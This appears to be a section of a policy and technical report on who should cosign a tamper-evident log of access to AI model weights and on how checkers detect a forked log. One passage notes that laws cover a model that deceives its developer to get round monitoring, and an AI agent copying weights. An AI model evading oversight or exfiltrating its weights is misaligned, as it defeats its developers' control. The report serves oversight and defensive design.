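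US rules also ban auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit, including outsourced internal audit, and the audit committee must approve other services in advance. Running a witness is probably allowed, since the audit firm would make no decisions for the developer, but the firm should confirm this before checkers rely on its cosignatures.

Arthur Andersen had a great deal to lose when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, it earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work for Enron. The firm collapsed in 2002 after approving Enron's misleading accounts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditing.

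An auditing firm would find it harder to excuse a false cosignature than a lenient audit. Accounts involve estimates that a friendly auditor can defend, but if the firm's signature appeared on two conflicting trees, it could say only that someone had stolen its key or that its machine had failed.

### Specialist security and AI auditors

Specialists are the best equipped to run a witness, and some already work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access similar to an employee's for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

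The arrangements made for evaluators would not suit a witness. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six with company equipment and workspace. Company equipment makes sense for people who examine confidential material, but a witness running on it would fail the test of sole control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, but a witness has to run for years.

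Payment by the client is harder to fix. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Trail of Bits avoids the problem by auditing Signal's log unpaid, but a developer can't count on finding a volunteer.

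Brundage and colleagues argue that a fee that doesn't depend on the findings isn't enough, because the auditor may still worry about losing future work. Other professions often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Suppose a specialist firm earns $10 million a year, of which $3 million comes from testing the developer's models and $50,000 from running its witness. The witness brings in 0.5% of the firm's income, but the developer could threaten to withdraw both kinds of work, which together bring in about 30%.

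A client could also buy its auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Confidentiality

According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and sometimes even their identity is secret. A witness whose identity is secret would be useless, because checkers need its name and public key.

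Recent agreements are more open. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, although EconoTimes says Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. At OpenAI, Apollo may have to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

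Such limits are reasonable for a report on how a company trains its models. But a witness's evidence of a fork reveals no log entries, so the developer has no good security reason to review it before the witness releases it.

A company can also deliver less than it voluntarily promised. Altman had publicly promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's new programme falls far short. A witness's rights should be in a binding contract before anyone relies on the log.

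### Contract terms for a paid witness

The contract should be with a board committee or trust, so that management can't renegotiate it alone. These terms would deal with the main weaknesses:

| Weakness | Term |
|---|---|
| The developer could reach the key | The witness creates and keeps its key and records on machines that the developer neither owns nor administers. |
| A confidentiality clause could silence the witness | Tree heads, proofs and refused requests are not confidential. The witness must send proof of a fork to every checker within 24 hours, without asking the developer first. |
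| The developer could stop paying | The developer pays three years' fees in advance to an independent account holder, who releases them whatever the witness finds. |
| Management could dismiss the witness | Dismissal needs six months' notice, the agreement of the outside checkers and a replacement already in service. |
| The firm could depend on the developer for other work | The firm publishes its total income from the developer each year and gives up the role if the share passes an agreed limit. |
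| Staff could have a personal interest | Nobody who runs the witness owns shares in the developer or has worked there in the past two years. |
| The developer could buy the firm | The appointment ends if the developer or one of its major investors acquires a stake. |
| A low liability limit could make false signatures cheap | The limit doesn't apply to deliberate false signing, and checkers can enforce the contract themselves. |
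| The developer could sue over an alarm | The developer gives up claims over alarms that the witness raises in good faith. |

An invalid consistency proof from the developer may be the result of a technical fault, so the contract could give the developer a day to send a valid one before the witness alerts the checkers. The witness would not need to wait if it had two conflicting tree heads signed by the developer.

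Each year, a named partner at the firm should also sign a statement that the witness cosigned only one history and that nobody else had access to its key. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results. The statement should say whether the firm left anything out at the developer's request. As a precedent, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions concealed nothing important to its conclusions.

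### Verdict on each candidate

The ratings below assume that the committee and the trust hire an outside firm to run the machine.

| Candidate | Independence | Sole control | Reliability | Freedom and duty to speak | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual director | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Committee with its own adviser | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
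| Separate trust | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Internal audit | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Financial auditor | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Specialist on a typical contract | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Specialist on the terms above | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Checkers should not count an individual director's witness towards the quorum. A director who doesn't want to take other witnesses on trust has good reason to run a private one and require its cosignature on top of the normal quorum.

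A committee is acceptable as a single witness if its adviser must report conflicts to everyone. Whoever controls the board can replace the committee, but the adviser's contract can outlast its members. A trust is better because its members have no shares to protect. But they have little to lose beyond their reputations, so the firm they hire should carry financial liability.

Internal audit should monitor the log and leave witnessing to others, although a developer with a completely isolated network may have nobody else available. An internal witness there might stop a lone administrator from forking the log, but it would offer little protection against senior executives.

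The financial auditor is a good candidate if it accepts liability for its cosignatures. It has a conflict of interest because it has a large audit fee to protect, but a proven false signature could cost it far more than losing that fee.

A specialist is the strongest candidate under the terms above, but a poor one under a typical confidential contract. Anthropic has already let METR into its offices and given up its veto over METR's conclusions, and a witness needs far less access than that. This is evidence against the objection, which a developer may raise, that no company would agree to the terms above.

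## Regulators, rival labs and other outsiders as witnesses

Directors, trusts and audit firms can witness a weight-access log only if the developer agrees, and the developer usually pays them. A regulator could demand to be a witness if the law gave it that power. So far, none of the three US states with comprehensive laws on advanced AI requires a developer to log access to its weights, let alone to have outsiders cosign the log. The European Union's code of practice calls for some related records but doesn't appear to require witnesses either.

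### What state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's new AI safety law share most of their wording. Each requires developers of the largest models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders.

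All three laws also make developers report unauthorised access to weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a database copy of the Californian law; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Yes | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
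| Time to report access that causes death or injury | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Log of access to weights | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside witnesses | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Under these laws, the developer wouldn't have to report engineer B's unapproved copy unless it caused a death or injury, and a thief could use the weights for months before that happened. The developer might have to report a copy made by an AI agent even if no one was hurt, because the laws separately cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must, however, show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

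Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor must receive all "reasonably necessary" materials, which could well include an access log. But the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove materials. Auditors who accepted those terms in full couldn't take a tree head away in 2028 and compare it with the log in 2029. Auditors should negotiate an exception for tree heads, which reveal no entries.

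A developer can make witnessing legally binding without any new law by promising it in its safety framework. A materially false statement about its compliance would also be a violation. In New York, the penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for such companies. The publicity may matter more, since a developer that drops the promise must publish the new framework and explain the change within 30 days.

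New York's regulator could perhaps go further on its own. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider extra reporting requirements, so it could probably ask developers for regular tree heads. It seems doubtful that it could also require them to collect cosignatures from other organisations.

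### Audit laws on the way

Lawmakers have focused more on audits than on logs. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. California added two more laws on the subject in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, according to the California State Senate, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

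*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, says that AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. A witness that sees only hashes might not count as an auditor, but a firm that also reads the entries should check before starting whether it must register. The summary also says that Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system.

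The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require outside verifiers to check each year that each developer follows its framework. The state would accredit the verifiers and decide how much access they get. Those access rules would be a good place to give verifiers the right to keep tree heads.

A federal bill could override much of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. An auditor who compared tree heads only at those visits could miss a fork for six months. A developer that promises witnesses in its state-mandated framework should therefore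 make the same promise in a contract, which the suspension would be less likely to affect.

### The EU code and the separate logging duty

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail for general-purpose models to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, under the code's safety and security chapter developers should keep an internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, and prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices.

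That register would help a monitor look for copies that bypass the access log, but it shows only where the weights are, not who opened them at a given time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations outside Europe, so a witness requirement in it might spread.

From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could presumably request an access log, but without cosignatures it couldn't tell whether the developer had sent the same version that the developer's own security team reads.

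The Act's separate logging duty, in Article 12, requires high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, to record events automatically while they run. The log of a hiring tool might show when someone used it and on which job applications, but not that an engineer had copied its weights.

### A proposal for government witnesses

Hard Witness proposes that each AI safety institute or regulator run its own witness, and names the UK and US institutes and the EU's AI Office as candidates. The proposal comes from a vendor and concerns records of AI models in use. Applying it to weights is an analogy, but a close one, because a witness does the same work whatever the entries describe.

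The proposal would require little work from a government. Hard Witness estimates that an institute would need two working days to try the checking software, and that a joint trial would take about a week of one engineer's time. However, its suggested quorum of three out of five witnesses is below Möller's minimum of four, so a single dishonest witness would be enough to allow a fork.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation company Apollo Research, recommends that developers share the capabilities, test results and safety measures of their internal AI systems with government agencies, perhaps in return for energy or help with security. A developer that accepted such a deal would have little reason to object to sending an hourly tree head, which discloses much less.

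Regulators are well placed to be independent witnesses because a developer can't dismiss them, buy them or threaten to take its business elsewhere. New York will charge each large developer a share of its AI office's running costs, so a witness there wouldn't need a fee from the company it watches.

The field is small, so people who work for regulators may have ties to the developers they oversee. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to check what AI companies say about their own safety. One author has since joined the state office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a regulator should keep anyone who is negotiating a job with a developer away from the witness's key. The New York bill would let the state impose a waiting period on verifiers' staff.

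The reliability of state offices is harder to judge. They will handle incident reports within days and risk summaries every three months, while a witness has to respond every hour or every ten minutes. California and Illinois assigned the reports and summaries to emergency-management agencies, which are at least used to responding at night. New York's financial regulator has more experience supervising companies. Any of them could hire a firm to run the witness, as long as the developer had no say in choosing the firm.

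Security institutes have more technical staff. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But an institute's priorities can change quickly, as in 2025, when the US government refocused its institute on national security, including the search for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. The US institute tests American models under voluntary agreements. A witness that depends on such an agreement could disappear after a change of minister, so a regulator with duties set by statute is a safer long-term choice.

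### Secrecy and a government that wants the log altered

A regulator that finds a fork may not feel free to disclose it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. It lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and national security. The list doesn't include the developer's directors or auditors, who may be the ones seeing the false history.

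The regulator should therefore accept the same disclosure terms as a paid witness before it signs anything, and its software should automatically alert every checker to any conflict. An official would then have to intervene to keep a conflict secret, rather than get permission to disclose it.

The case is harder when the government itself wants to hide an access. Suppose an intelligence agency obtains a copy of the weights and orders the developer to conceal the access from the board and from foreign regulators. If the security team had already seen the log entry, the developer couldn't omit it from every copy of the log. It would have to fork the log, which would require a quorum of cosignatures on each tree.

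A secrecy order alone wouldn't get the government the cosignatures it needs for the second tree. A witness under such an order can still refuse to sign, and the directors' software would reject the tree without the cosignatures. The government would have to force witnesses to sign or take their keys.

Private companies can fight such an order in court. In 2016, Apple resisted a US order to write software that would help the FBI open a locked iPhone, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way to unlock the phone. A regulator's staff would be less able to resist an instruction from their own government. A government witness therefore protects well against a dishonest company but only weakly against the government it belongs to.

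### Witnesses in several countries

Choosing witnesses from several countries would prevent any single government from controlling them all. Stix and colleagues list public AI institutes in Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France as of April 2025, along with the EU's AI Office. These bodies already belong to an international network. Hurel and colleagues complain that governments and evaluators don't always share their testing methods, but witnesses only need to use the same protocol.

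Under a 5-of-7 rule, at least three witnesses must sign both trees to fork the log. No country should therefore have more than two, and allies that share intelligence may need to count as one country:

| US | UK | France | Japan | Singapore | Could one government fork the log? | Could the US and UK do it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
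| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No | No |

In the last two rows, the log would also keep running if any one government withdrew its country's witnesses in a trade dispute.

Who can give orders to a witness's operator matters more than where the machine is. A witness in Dublin that runs on an American company's cloud is partly subject to American courts, since US law lets them demand data that American providers hold abroad. The checkers should count it under both Ireland and the United States.

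A developer, and even more so its own government, may object to sending anything to a foreign state. If the developer sends only padded tree heads at fixed times, the foreign witness would learn almost nothing. It also couldn't fabricate proof of a fork, because it doesn't have the developer's signing key.

### Rival labs

The idea of using rival labs comes from certificate logs, where engineers have proposed that operators act as witnesses for one another. Google, Geomys and IPng Networks already run both certificate logs and test witnesses. AI developers are at least as well equipped, since they have engineers on call day and night and understand what stolen weights are worth. They would also gain customers if a competitor lost its reputation. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that at least one of its competitors would be willing to publish evidence against it.

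The analogy has limits, though. Certificate logs are public, so their operators learn no secrets by watching one another. If an operator misbehaves, browser makers can stop accepting its log, as Chrome did with TrustAsia's, but nobody has comparable power over an AI developer's access log.

A rival acting as a witness could raise a false alarm. It can't forge two conflicting tree heads, but it could claim that the developer had sent an invalid consistency proof. The log's signature covers the tree head but not the proof sent with it, so the rival could change a few hashes in a valid request and publish the result as evidence. Checkers should respond to such a claim by asking the developer for a fresh proof, which they can verify themselves.

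A rival lab serving as a witness could do more damage by withholding its signature than by making a false accusation. It could stop signing on the morning of a competitor's launch and blame a broken server. Directors could wait for the next tree head, but servers behind a decryption gate might be unable to load the new model, so no gate should depend on a competitor's cosignature.

Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals generally may not share information that helps them predict each other's commercial plans, and the growth of an unpadded log could reveal how heavily a lab is training. If the large labs cosigned one another's logs but jointly refused to cosign a smaller developer's, that developer could complain of a boycott. The labs should have a competition lawyer review their cosigning terms, then publish them and open them to any developer.

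Some rivals aren't independent. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Illinois wouldn't let a firm with such a stake perform Anthropic's yearly audit, and checkers should apply the same standard to a witness.

### Labs that witness each other

If two labs witness each other's logs, each has a reason to be lenient. A lab that finds a fork in the other's log might keep quiet in the hope that the other would one day do the same for it. Labs may also fear that a scandal at one of them would bring stricter laws for everyone.

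Arranging the labs in a ring reduces the first danger. If A witnesses B, B witnesses C, C witnesses D and D witnesses A, no lab can directly repay a favour or take revenge. A ring doesn't help with a fear that all four labs share. Automatic publication is a better safeguard. Each witness sends a copy of every request to an independent archive as soon as the request arrives, so a lab that wanted to protect a competitor would have to tamper with its own witness, which is a much bigger step than staying silent.

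The quorum rule also has to account for collusion. If OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all witnessed one another's logs, each log would have three rivals among its witnesses. Three colluding witnesses are the minimum needed for a fork under a 5-of-7 rule, so checkers should count at most two rivals toward the quorum, and preferably only one.

The attacker who compromises one lab could also compromise the rivals acting as its witnesses. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were between RAND's second and third security levels. RAND's third level isn't meant to stop the most capable states. A state that broke into one lab to steal weights would probably be trying to enter the others too, and could take their witness keys if it got in.

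Two existing collaborations among labs are encouraging, but both address a common problem, and neither requires one lab to accuse another. Thiergart helps lead a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working out how to reach the fifth security level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has agreed that the role of outside assessors includes confirming a developer's own tests and repeating them by independent methods.

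The closest precedent for reciprocal witnessing is from summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, including unflattering ones. This suggests that rivals will sometimes agree to criticise each other in public. But both companies had agreed in advance and could prepare for publication, whereas a witness may have to expose a competitor without warning, years after the people who signed the agreement have left.

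### Infrastructure companies, universities, insurers and cloud hosts

The ratings below use the same five tests applied to directors and auditors. They assume ordinary working arrangements, without the special contract terms proposed for a paid specialist.

| Candidate | Independence | Sole control | Reliability | Freedom and duty to speak | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Fairly strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
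| Security institute at home | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Security institute abroad | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rival lab | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Infrastructure company | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Public witness network | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| University department | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
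| Research network operator | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Technical non-profit | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Insurer | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Developer's cloud host | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate |

Infrastructure companies are the most practical witnesses. Cloudflare already checks the key logs of Signal and WhatsApp, and its customers would have reason to leave if it signed two conflicting histories of the same log. An AI developer may be one of those customers but is unlikely to provide much of the company's income. A contract would still have to require the company to report conflicts.

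The public witness network's operators have no client to please and nothing confidential to protect, but they also have no duty to respond to inquiries. To join, the developer would have to put its log's name and public key on a shared list. This would reveal that the log exists, though a developer that wants credit for keeping one may not mind.

Universities last for centuries and their researchers expect to publish what they find, but a server in a computer science department may depend on one doctoral student. National research network operators are a better choice because they already run equipment around the clock. NORDUnet, for example, has hosted a certificate log. Before counting any academic witness, checkers should ask how much money or free computing its department receives from AI developers.

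Much the same goes for non-profits. The one behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, runs its own certificate logs and would make a reliable witness. A small campaign group probably wouldn't, although its opinions are less of a problem in a witness than in an evaluator, because even a group that wants AI development to stop can't make an honest log look forked.

An insurer that covers the theft of model weights would want an accurate log to price the policy and investigate claims. But it might prefer a quiet settlement to a public alarm, and the developer could move to another insurer the next year. The insurer could do more good by refusing to cover developers without a witnessed log than by acting as a witness itself. Its investigators would then rely on the cosignatures when they check the log.

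The cloud company that hosts the weights has the technical skill to be a witness but is otherwise the worst candidate in the table. It may own shares in the developer, and it controls machines on which the log may run. Its records are more useful than its cosignature would be. Storage and network logs that the developer can't edit might show a terabyte leaving a server at 11:20, even if the developer never logged the copy.

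## Choosing the witness set and acting when a check fails

Every candidate has weaknesses, so checkers should choose witnesses that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. As an illustration, suppose an American developer has the seven witnesses below and its checkers require five cosignatures:

| Witness | Who runs the machine | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | A security adviser that the committee hires | United States |
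| Audit firm | The firm's own staff | United Kingdom |
| Public body A | An AI security institute | France |
| Public body B | A regulator | Japan |
| Rival lab | The lab's own engineers | France |
| University | The national research network | Singapore |
| Security company | The company's own staff | Japan |

Under a 5-of-7 rule, the developer needs ten cosignatures to fork the log, five for each tree. If each witness signs only one tree, the developer gets at most seven, so at least three witnesses must sign both. No government in the example has authority over more than two witnesses, so none could compel all three.

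| What goes wrong | Most cosignatures for two trees | Can the developer fork the log? | Witnesses left if the affected ones stop signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive controls the committee's witness | 8 | No | 6 |
| The audit firm signs whatever the developer sends | 8 | No | 6 |
| A secrecy order forces public body A to sign both trees | 8 | No | 6 |
| Any two witnesses collude with the developer | 9 | No | 5 |
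| Two witnesses are offline | 7 | No | 5 |
| Two are offline and another refuses to sign | 7 | No | 4, so the log halts |
| The first three problems happen together | 10 | Yes | 4, so the log halts |

The table applies only if directors read the log on devices the company doesn't manage, because software on a company laptop could display five valid cosignatures beside any tree.

A captured audit firm does more harm if it is also the log's only outside monitor, because nobody outside the company would then read the entries honestly. The committee shouldn't hire its adviser from the audit firm's consulting arm, because one captured firm would then control two witnesses.

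An order that only forbids public body A to speak is less serious, since the other six witnesses can still report what they see. If the French government orders public body A to sign both trees and gives the French rival lab the same order, the developer has nine cosignatures across the two trees.

With nine, the developer needs only one more cosignature, which might come from an honest witness that has restored an old backup and lost its record of signing the true tree.

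Witnesses that return after an outage also have old records, so the developer could get them to sign the false tree. But two returning witnesses and two colluders would give that tree only four cosignatures.

### Starting with three witnesses

A cheaper set might consist of the audit firm, the security company and public body A. The table compares this set with the full one. The comparison assumes that each witness independently has a 5% chance of being willing to sign both trees, which is an arbitrary figure.

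| Rule | Witnesses that must sign both trees for a fork | Chance that enough would do so |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 14% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0.01% |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 6-of-7 | 5 | 0.0006% |

The 3-of-3 rule is about 30 times less likely to allow a fork than 5-of-7, because the developer has to corrupt three particular witnesses instead of any three of seven. The larger set mainly helps the log keep running when a witness fails, which cuts the expected time without a quorum from 11 days a year to 18 minutes. Three witnesses are therefore a sound start for a log that directors check once a quarter, but not for one that controls a decryption gate. If directors agreed to accept two cosignatures during a long outage, the chance of a fork would rise to 14%.

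The checkers can later add witnesses one at a time, moving from 3-of-3 to 4-of-4, 4-of-5, 5-of-6 and finally 5-of-7. At each step, a fork requires at least three witnesses to sign both trees, even while some checkers still use the previous rule.

### Requiring a public body

Checkers might also want at least one of the five cosignatures to come from a public body, which software could enforce. Valsorda's sample program builds its rule for accepting a tree head from two conditions, the right log name and a valid log signature. Checkers could combine "five of seven" with "at least one of the two public bodies" in the same way.

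This rule gives little protection against a fork. Suppose the committee's adviser, the audit firm and the security company sign both trees. The developer gets public body A and the rival lab to sign one tree, and public body B and the university to sign the other. Each tree then has five cosignatures, including one from a public body.

Requiring both public bodies would prevent this, but either could then halt the log. A better rule would replace the university with a third public body and require two of the three. As with an audit firm's three machines, a fork would then need at least one body to sign both trees, and the log could still run with one body offline.

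### The first tree head and the witness list

The developer creates the log with a single entry containing the log's rules. Every checker and witness then records the log's name, public key and first root hash, and they compare the full hash in person or by telephone. If the developer already has an older log without witnesses, the first entry should also include that log's last tree head. This prevents later changes to the old log but can't show whether the developer had already rewritten it.

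Every checker needs the same witness list. The list should be a single file containing a version number, the log's name and key, each witness's name and key, the quorum, and the maximum age of a tree head. The developer can publish the list. If the log is confidential, an auditor can instead give each checker a copy.

The version number and signature should be in the same file as the list. In May 2020, a user of Google's list of certificate logs found that the servers were returning different versions of it, which caused the user's checks to fail. The user suggested binding each version of the list to its signature (O'Brien, 2020, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*).

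### The signing interval and maximum age

In the example, the developer could send a padded tree head to the witnesses every hour. Directors' software would reject any tree head whose cosignatures were more than 24 hours old, and the security team's limit would be two hours. The outside monitor would raise an alarm if a tree head were ten minutes late.

The log also needs a limit on how long an entry can wait before it enters the tree. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows at most one minute for certificate logs of the newest type. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* recommends a stricter rule, that a log confirm an entry only after signing and storing a tree head that includes it. Ayer counts 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025 and attributes at least six to software that accepted entries first and added them to the tree later. Some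 of those logs lost entries they had promised to include.

The operator of a weight-access log can follow Ayer's advice by storing an internal tree head every few seconds and sending only one per hour to witnesses. The developer's software should release the weights only after the log has confirmed the entry.

### Changing keys and members

The checkers should agree in advance who can change the witness list. In the group of ten checkers described earlier, the four directors and three security engineers could outvote the two auditors and the regulator. A change should therefore need seven votes, including at least two from the three outsiders. The developer can propose a change but shouldn't have a vote.

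Chrome introduces new certificate logs in stages. Certificate issuers shouldn't rely on a new log until every copy of the browser that enforces the rules recognises it. Copies ten weeks out of date stop enforcing the rules, which limits the wait. With only ten checkers, an auditor can get written confirmation from each that it has installed the new list. The departing witness keeps signing until all ten have confirmed. The developer should also add the new list to the log and get the old quorum to cosign it, so that anyone who missed the change can trace it later.

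A planned key change needs the same confirmation from all ten, and replacing a stolen key also requires a cut-off date. In May 2020, an intruder may have obtained the signing key of DigiCert's Log Server 2 through flaws in its server-management software. Chrome accepted the log's promises dated up to when the log stopped taking new certificates, about a day after the intrusion. O'Brien explained that an earlier date would have caused Chrome to reject properly logged certificates without protecting anyone, since each certificate also needed a promise from another log in good standing.

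If a witness's key is stolen, checkers should discount any cosignature it made after the earliest date on which the theft could have happened. A tree head with exactly five cosignatures is left with four if one of them is discounted. Checkers can fix this by getting five sound cosignatures on a later tree head and verifying that it extends the earlier one.

### Rehearsing a fork

The last step before anyone relies on the log is to fork a test log. The programming language Go has a public log of software checksums, and its developers use such a fork to test the program that checks the log. The test first gives the program a false tree, then switches it to the true one, and passes only if the program stops with a security error and prints proof of misbehaviour.

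The test then deletes the saved false tree head, and the program works normally again. A help desk could accidentally do the same thing by telling a director to clear the software's stored data. The director would lose both the alarm and the evidence, so the software should save a copy of the evidence elsewhere as soon as it detects a conflict.

Checkers should also test the software with a false record. OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026) describes a flaw in Go's program that let a malicious server supply content that wasn't in the log. A rehearsal could send directors a genuine cosigned tree head and a valid proof for one record, but attach a different record, which their software should reject.

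The test log must have its own key. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, showed that Izenpe, a certificate company, had used one key for both logs. Edgecombe submitted a certificate to the test log and received a promise to include it, which browsers would accept as coming from the real log. More than a day later, the real log still didn't contain the certificate. Izenpe said that only one certificate was a problem and shut down the test log, but Chrome removed the real log anyway. Ayer argued in the discussion that proof of a fork would be worthless if an operator could dismiss it by saying that one tree head came from another log.

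The developer should also build the test log from scratch. TrustAsia's conflicting tree heads in 2020 resulted from drills that used a copy of its live log. In the discussion that Ayer started, Al Cutter of Google pointed out that the copy had kept the live log's internal identifiers. With different identifiers, the misdirected requests would normally have failed with an error.

Public test witnesses are suitable for a rehearsal. Geomys publishes the number of requests, the errors and the size it has seen for each log, which would help diagnose problems. The organisers should tell the checkers that a rehearsal will take place within the month, but not on which day. They can then measure how long the evidence takes to reach all ten checkers, and note whether anyone asked the developer for an explanation before telling the others.

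### Faults that look like attacks

On 30 June 2021, a monitoring service run by Ayer raised an alarm about DigiCert's Yeti 2022 certificate log. The service had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root that didn't match the signed one. Google's Chrome team and another monitor's user had also noticed problems. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how they traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash wasn't in the tree.

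DigiCert reported that one bit had changed before the log signed the tree head. Ayer checked this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and found that one of the resulting hashes was in the tree and led to the signed root. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log. Finding different data that matched the damaged hash was infeasible, and DigiCert couldn't correct the root because it had already signed a tree head for that size. The log stopped accepting certificates, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Ayer contrasted this with a fault in another log, Nimbus 2018, whose tree was correct but whose server returned the wrong entries. Its operator could fix that by returning the right ones.

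Witnesses would not have noticed the fault in Yeti 2022, because the damaged hash was part of every later tree and consistency proofs would still have worked. A monitor has to hash the entries to find such a fault, and in a confidential log it needs the original record and salt to confirm that only one bit changed. A developer couldn't substitute a different record and blame a flipped bit, because finding two records whose hashes differ by one bit is nearly as hard as finding two with the same hash.

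Ayer traced only one of the 23 certificate-log failures to a security compromise. We can't infer from this that a fault in a weight-access log is probably innocent, because an AI developer might have an unapproved copy of the weights to hide, while certificate log operators rarely have anything to gain from a fork.

Chrome treats accidental and deliberate violations alike because it can't tell them apart. It can retire a log without much disruption because certificates carry promises from several logs. A weight-access log usually has no substitute, so after a fault that can't be repaired, the checkers should keep the old log readable and approve a successor. The successor's first entry should contain the old log's last cosigned tree head, any damaged records, and an explanation of the fault.

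### A refused cosignature

A witness usually refuses for an ordinary reason, such as a lost reply, and the log should resolve the refusal within minutes by retrying. In the seven-witness example, though, the log reaches its quorum even if two witnesses refuse every request, so the directors' software would show nothing wrong. Any refusal that lasts beyond the next hourly tree head should therefore raise its own alarm.

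The checkers should appoint an outside auditor as incident lead before any check fails. When a witness refuses a request, the lead gets the request from the witness rather than from the developer. The outside monitor then calculates a fresh consistency proof from its own copy of the entries and sends it to the witness with the log's latest signed tree head. If the witness accepts the proof, the developer's software probably sent a bad one. If the witness rejects it, the lead asks for the last tree head the witness cosigned and compares it with the monitor's copy. A mismatch means the log has forked or the monitor's copy is faulty.

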